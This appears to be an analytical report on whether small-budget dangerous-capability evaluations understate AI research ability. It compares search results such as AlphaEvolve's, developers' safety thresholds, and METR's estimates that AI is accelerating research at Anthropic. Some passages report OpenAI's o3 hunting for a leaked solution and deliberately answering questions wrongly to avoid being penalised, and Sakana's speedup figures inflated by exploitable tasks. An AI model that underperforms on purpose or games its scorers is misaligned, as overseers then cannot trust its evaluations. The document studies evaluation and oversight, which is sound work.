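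In *log analysis*, evaluators study how an agent reached its result by examining its instructions, its reasoning, the commands it ran and how its answer was graded. In one case that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 looked for a leaked solution but didn't find it, so a pass-or-fail score would not have shown the attempt. Logs can also reveal ability that scores miss. On a test of airline customer service, Kirgis and colleagues found that mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had caused scores to understate by nearly 50% how often leading agents could succeed five times in a row.

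Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis costs far less than running more evaluations, but they don't claim it is sufficient. A long run can contain thousands of steps, and it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. Outsiders also need access to the logs, but for most discoveries that companies announce, they have only the winning program and the company's description of how it was found.

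### Which results survive

The table applies these checks to results from several searches.

| Result | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's 4×4 matrix algorithm | Exact algebra | Correct with 48 multiplications |
| AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional Kakeya sets | Computer-checked proof | Correct for every prime in the stated class |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication kernel | Held-out matrix shapes, then use at Google | 23% faster on average |
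| Sakana's average speedup on 200 tasks | Removing exploitable tasks | Fell from 3.13x to 1.49x |
| IBM's code with 32 logical qubits | Exact computation | Distance of 2, not 14 |
| Automatically designed AIME scaffolds | New questions and repeated tests | Worse than a majority vote |

The matrix algorithm is the safest of these results. Anyone can multiply out its 48 products and confirm that they give every entry of the answer. This check has no noise, so it doesn't matter how many attempts Google made or whether its scorer had flaws.

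The evidence for the kernel is less complete because outsiders can't repeat Google's measurements. But changing tile sizes can't make the answers wrong, and Google pays for the computing used to train Gemini, so it has a strong reason to notice if the kernel isn't faster.

The results that survived are mostly modest improvements, such as using 48 multiplications instead of 49, and the ones that failed had looked much more impressive. When a search appears to beat well-optimised code by a factor of 50, a flaw in the scorer is usually more likely than a real gain, and researchers should rule it out before crediting the model.

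## Whether dangerous-capability evaluations would miss this ability

A dangerous-capability evaluation with a small budget can miss solutions that a long search would find. Whether this leads the developer to make a bad decision about safeguards depends on its threshold for dangerous capability. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all set that threshold at changes to a whole research programme, which require far more than a faster kernel.

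### The levels that trigger safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) each define two levels of AI research ability. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress.

| Developer | Level | What it takes to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 |
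| OpenAI | Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google | Acceleration level 1 | Google has used the model to speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate |
| Google | Automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost |
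| Anthropic | AI research threshold | AI doubles the pace of progress |

OpenAI's example of a new generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. It says this step would take four weeks at the accelerated pace, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A model at the High level needs stronger security. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards that level requires. These definitions may change. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach, but in August *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising it.

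Google's automation level requires a model to do a team's work at a similar cost, so a search that reached the same results for ten times the money would not qualify. The acceleration level has no price limit, but a model can reach it only after Google has used the model and progress has sped up.

In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers and had not accelerated research enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included an updated version of the threshold.

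### What the developers run

Google runs "early warning evaluations" in which it tries to give models a suitable scaffold and enough compute for the risk in question. It wants to assess the systems people are likely to build with a model, as well as the model alone. That is the right aim for anyone worried about search, but Google's framework doesn't specify the number of attempts, token limit or spending, so a reader can't tell whether enough compute means ten attempts or ten thousand.

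Google fully assesses a new model before its first external release, and may run lighter checks on later versions. Its engineers could use the model in a search well before then. Google partly covers this gap with alert thresholds, which it sets slightly below the critical levels to allow for progress between assessments.

OpenAI combines automated evaluations, which it can repeat for each new model, with occasional deeper studies that check them. It aims to measure the full extent of a model's abilities but doesn't commit to a budget. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, points out that AI self-improvement was the only tracked risk without any outside evaluators in GPT-5.5's system card, the report OpenAI published on the model's abilities and risks. Outside groups tested the model's biological and computer security abilities.

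Anthropic has relied heavily on evidence that outsiders can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the company's February 2026 risk report, lists internal research evaluations, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey. Because the evaluations are private, outsiders can't check how many attempts or tokens the models had.

In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because of its size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it.

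In its public conclusions, Anthropic often compares a new model with an earlier one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic likewise judged Claude Opus 5 comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in AI research. Such comparisons are reasonable if both models are tested with the relevant budget, but testing with a small budget can rank them in the wrong order.

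Published budgets can also be wrong. Six days after releasing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic corrected the stated budget for one test from a million tokens to unlimited. That difference matters a lot to anyone comparing the result with another company's.

### The case that evaluations understate ability

The argument that these evaluations miss research ability has three premises and a conclusion:

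1. Search systems use the same models that developers evaluate.
2. Evaluations spend less on each problem than search systems do.
3. Spending more on a problem produces better results.
4. Evaluations therefore understate the models' research ability.

Search-heavy research systems usually use the same models that standard evaluations test, although the people who frame the problems deserve some of the credit for the results. The need for such people should not reassure a developer, because it employs hundreds of them. Google expects any acceleration of AI research to come from models combined with workflows, and it counts the combined result when it applies its acceleration level.

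It is harder to say how often evaluations spend less. METR's kernel study spent up to 35 times as much as the original test, but many developers don't publish their budgets, and the usual budgets for some software benchmarks are already large. Kirgis and colleagues add that whether a token limit is a flaw depends on what the test is said to measure. If that is a model's general ability, a tight limit makes the score too low. If it is only the performance of one model with one scaffold and one budget, the score can be accurate, but people may be wrong to apply it to other situations.

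An AI developer has the money and the motive to run a large search for AI research, even if few outsiders can pay for one. Google makes the same point in its framework. It expects attackers in other fields to put more work into eliciting a model's abilities than its evaluators do, but it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. It therefore allows itself to use its own research progress as evidence, alongside formal evaluations.

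More spending helps on many tasks. Besides the kernel and mathematics results, Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Folkerts and colleagues in which computer security agents' scores rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens they used, across several orders of magnitude. Most of these tasks can be scored easily and reliably. But a much larger budget barely changed scores on medical conversations, and agents with thousands of dollars to spend failed to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers.

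An evaluation with a small budget will often understate what a model can do, but this conclusion is limited to work on kernels, training code and algorithms. Such an underestimate doesn't necessarily lead a developer to wrongly place the model below a threshold, because the thresholds concern the speed of research as a whole.

### How much of research a search would have to cover

Suppose that work suited to search takes up a share f of the time in a research programme, and that search makes it s times faster. If the rest of the work goes at the old pace, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of

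1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Even if search instantly completed the fraction f of research work that suits it, the overall speedup could not exceed 1 / (1 − f). At least half of all research work would have to suit search to reach Anthropic's twofold threshold, and at least 80% to reach OpenAI's fivefold speedup.

Readers of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, discussed the same limit for programming. If researchers spend half their time on other work, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding could only double their code output. One commenter added that faster coding might let a company test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

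The formula underestimates the gain if people change how they work. A team that can tune kernels with almost no effort might choose model designs that need a lot of tuning, and a team that can run experiments overnight without supervision may redesign its projects around them. The formula overestimates the gain if the extra output has to wait for something else, such as chips or an expert's judgement.

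AlphaEvolve gives a rough check, because Google trained the models, ran the search and set the threshold. AlphaEvolve's savings in Gemini's training time and Google's data centres together add less than 2% to Google's effective computing power. Even if Google had used AlphaEvolve as its evaluation of Gemini 2.0, it would have found nothing close to a substantial acceleration of AI progress. A smaller test could have missed AlphaEvolve's real discoveries and still led to the right decision about safeguards.

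A small test would have detected some of this ability. Gideoni and colleagues found that the newer Gemini 2.5 models, using a very simple search and $20 per problem, matched some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results but not others. An evaluator with good scorers and a budget of a few hundred dollars would have learned that the models could make discoveries of this kind, but not which discoveries they could make.

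These results come from 2024 and 2025 models, which were far below the thresholds. Missing a few percentage points of acceleration matters much more when a developer is already near a factor of two, as Anthropic was by late 2026.

### Measuring acceleration instead of tasks

Anthropic's own measures show that results on a single task can improve without a matching speedup in a whole research programme. In one of its tests, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small language model. Claude's speedup rose from about 3x to 52x in a year, roughly a 17-fold increase, but nobody claims that Anthropic's research sped up by that much. The task has an exact scorer and much room for improvement, like the problems on which search does best.

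A broader measure comes from a September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development, which reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. If Claude did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because the work it leads still takes time and supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, so the figure needs an independent check.

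OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. This resembles the High level in OpenAI's framework, though an intern is presumably less useful than a good mid-career engineer. OpenAI's claim is also based on its own measurements.

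Anthropic's twofold test goes further by asking about the pace of progress itself. The table shows how quickly the answer changed during 2026.

| Date | Assessment | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic on Claude Opus 5 | Below the threshold |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI speeds up research, but by less than a factor of two |
| September | Anthropic on Claude Opus 5.5 | Below the threshold |
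| 5 November | METR's outside assessment | Capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model is below the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | Threshold met |

Anthropic based the November decision on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen from current models. As Zinner notes, the company can therefore place Mythos 5.2 below the threshold and still conclude that the threshold has been met.

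The August conclusion was less certain than it looked. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the risk report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

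thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the Opus 5.5 system card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its acceleration threshold. A yes-or-no answer can hide how close a developer is, and a rough estimate with a range would have been more useful to the public in August.

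### How METR measured the speedup

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure this kind of acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

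The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR found that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

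METR then estimated how much of the speedup was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On these figures, AI would be responsible for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below two. The same calculation gives about 2.4 at the top of the confidence interval. The evidence is therefore compatible with a factor above or below two, and the result depends heavily on a guess about causes.

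The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a very different figure. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. By the formula above, a 12-fold speedup on about 55% of the work would double the overall pace, so both figures could be right. But METR had already found that such survey answers are hard to calibrate, and a person can feel 12 times as productive without the company's models improving any faster. The polls are better evidence of how widely staff use AI than of how much it speeds up research.

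### What these measures catch and what they miss

A measure of acceleration includes everything the developer does with its models. If engineers find a better kernel or training method by running a search with thousands of attempts, the measure includes its effect on the pace of progress, and evaluators don't have to guess the right scaffold or budget. The measure also accounts for bottlenecks, so even a brilliant search result counts only for about as much as it saves, such as 1% of training time.

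AI research systems can also include unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that such models were behind much of the speedup and that they finished training between July and October 2026. An evaluation timed to a public launch could come months after a model started contributing to research.

Deliberate underperformance may also be easier to notice in ordinary research work. Kirgis and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer some questions wrongly to avoid being penalised for doing too well. Giving a model more attempts would not correct for this. A model that hid its ability in ordinary research work would have to underperform on many different tasks while people were relying on the results.

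The main weakness is that a developer can observe a year of faster progress only after the year has passed, when the more capable models already exist. Anthropic tried to avoid this in November by basing its decision on expected future models, which is sensible but requires a forecast. The index also consists of benchmarks, so METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Faster progress on such tasks may not mean faster progress in choosing research questions.

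Outsiders can't check most of the evidence either. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster too. That is a real risk, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's word for the central conclusions.

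Search-based tests can reveal an ability before a developer uses it widely, and measures of acceleration show the combined effect of all such abilities, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

### Publishing scores at several budgets

The simplest improvement is to publish a curve of scores against spending. An evaluator who runs 1,000 independent attempts doesn't need separate tests with 10 and 100, because the same data can supply all three points. If c of n attempts succeeded, the chance that a random group of k contains at least one success is

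1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in 1,000 attempts, this gives about 2% for groups of 10, 19% for groups of 100 and 75% for groups of 500. A reader could see at once that the model is unlikely to succeed in a small test and likely to succeed in a large one.

This method doesn't work for an evolutionary search, because the attempts depend on each other. For that kind of search, the evaluator can publish the best score so far at each level of spending, preferably from several runs. Either way, the curve is specific to one scaffold, and a better scaffold could raise it.

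OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests using *perplexity*, alongside other evaluations, as the basis for capability thresholds shared between companies. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it would leave out search altogether. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options.

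InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would miss the benefits of search for the same reason. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, but its perplexity on any given text stayed the same because its weights did not change. OpenAI's proposal would have to rely on its other evaluations to detect such gains.

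### Deciding when to stop

The two stopping points joelbkr proposes, a plateau in the score and the cost of human labour, suit different purposes. The labour cost is the better limit for thresholds about replacing researchers, and it matches Google's condition that an automated team must cost about the same as a human one. It also prevents a test from running forever on a task the model can't do.

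The cost of paying human experts is a poor limit on an evaluation's budget when the task is to make a discovery. Nobody knows what it would have cost to pay people to find AlphaEvolve's matrix algorithm, and a developer may spend far more than one expert's salary on an idea that makes every future model cheaper to train. When testing for discoveries, the developer should spend at least as much as it would spend to pursue one itself.

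Stopping at a plateau is also risky, because a longer run can still find a better type of method, as AlphaEvolve did on one autocorrelation problem. An evaluator could require the score to stay flat while the budget doubles, then start a few fresh runs before accepting the plateau, though this would still miss some late breakthroughs.

### Adding a search task and a safety margin

Most evaluation suites could include at least one open-ended problem with a reliable scorer and no obvious maximum score. Developers have many of these, because their engineers regularly improve private code. An evaluator could give the model the code from before an unpublished improvement and see whether a search matches or exceeds the engineers' gain. The model could not have seen the answer in training, and the hours the engineers spent on the improvement would provide a human comparison. The main disadvantage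 is that outsiders couldn't inspect the task, so an organization like METR would need access to it.

Evaluators who can't run a large search can instead require test scores to stay a set margin below the danger threshold. If scores follow a bell curve, going from ten attempts to a thousand raises the expected best score by about 1.7 standard deviations. If single attempts vary with a standard deviation of 10 points and the best of ten is 65, the best of a thousand should be about 82. With a danger threshold of 80, the system would score 15 points below the threshold on the ten-attempt test but should exceed it in the larger search.

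Such a margin covers only extra attempts, not better scaffolds, feedback or fine-tuning. Google's alert thresholds already include a margin for progress between assessments. If that margin also has to cover search, it should be larger, because a developer could both make progress and use more search before the next assessment. Similarly, when OpenAI suspects that a model is deliberately underperforming, it can use a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability. It could do the same when a test's budget is small.

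### What a search-based test would cost

Suppose a suite has ten research tasks, each with three independent runs, and each of the 30 runs produces 1,000 candidates. Suppose also that an expert costs $100 an hour and a chip costs $3 an hour.

| Item | Assumption for each run | Cost of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | $800, the price of eight hours of an expert's time | $24,000 |
| Scoring | Six minutes on one chip for each candidate | $9,000 |
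| Checking the winner and the logs | Three hours of an expert's time | $9,000 |
| Total | | $42,000 |

The $800 allows 80 cents per proposal, compared with about 12 cents in METR's kernel study, so it should be enough for fairly long attempts. Building the tasks would add a one-off cost, perhaps another $40,000 if each took an engineer a week. Even with that added, the first test would cost less than half the $220,000 that Adamczewski and Bloom spent on all their attempts with Astra. A large developer could easily repeat it for every major model, and an academic group could probably afford it once.

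The test's cost depends mostly on how long each candidate takes to score. If each took an hour instead of six minutes, scoring would cost $90,000 and the whole test $123,000. If each took 100 hours, which Novikov and colleagues consider feasible for AlphaEvolve, scoring alone would cost $9 million. An evaluation cascade would reduce that cost. But the tasks closest to real AI research are likely to be among the most expensive to score, because the only sure way to find out whether a new training method works on a large model is to train a large model with it.
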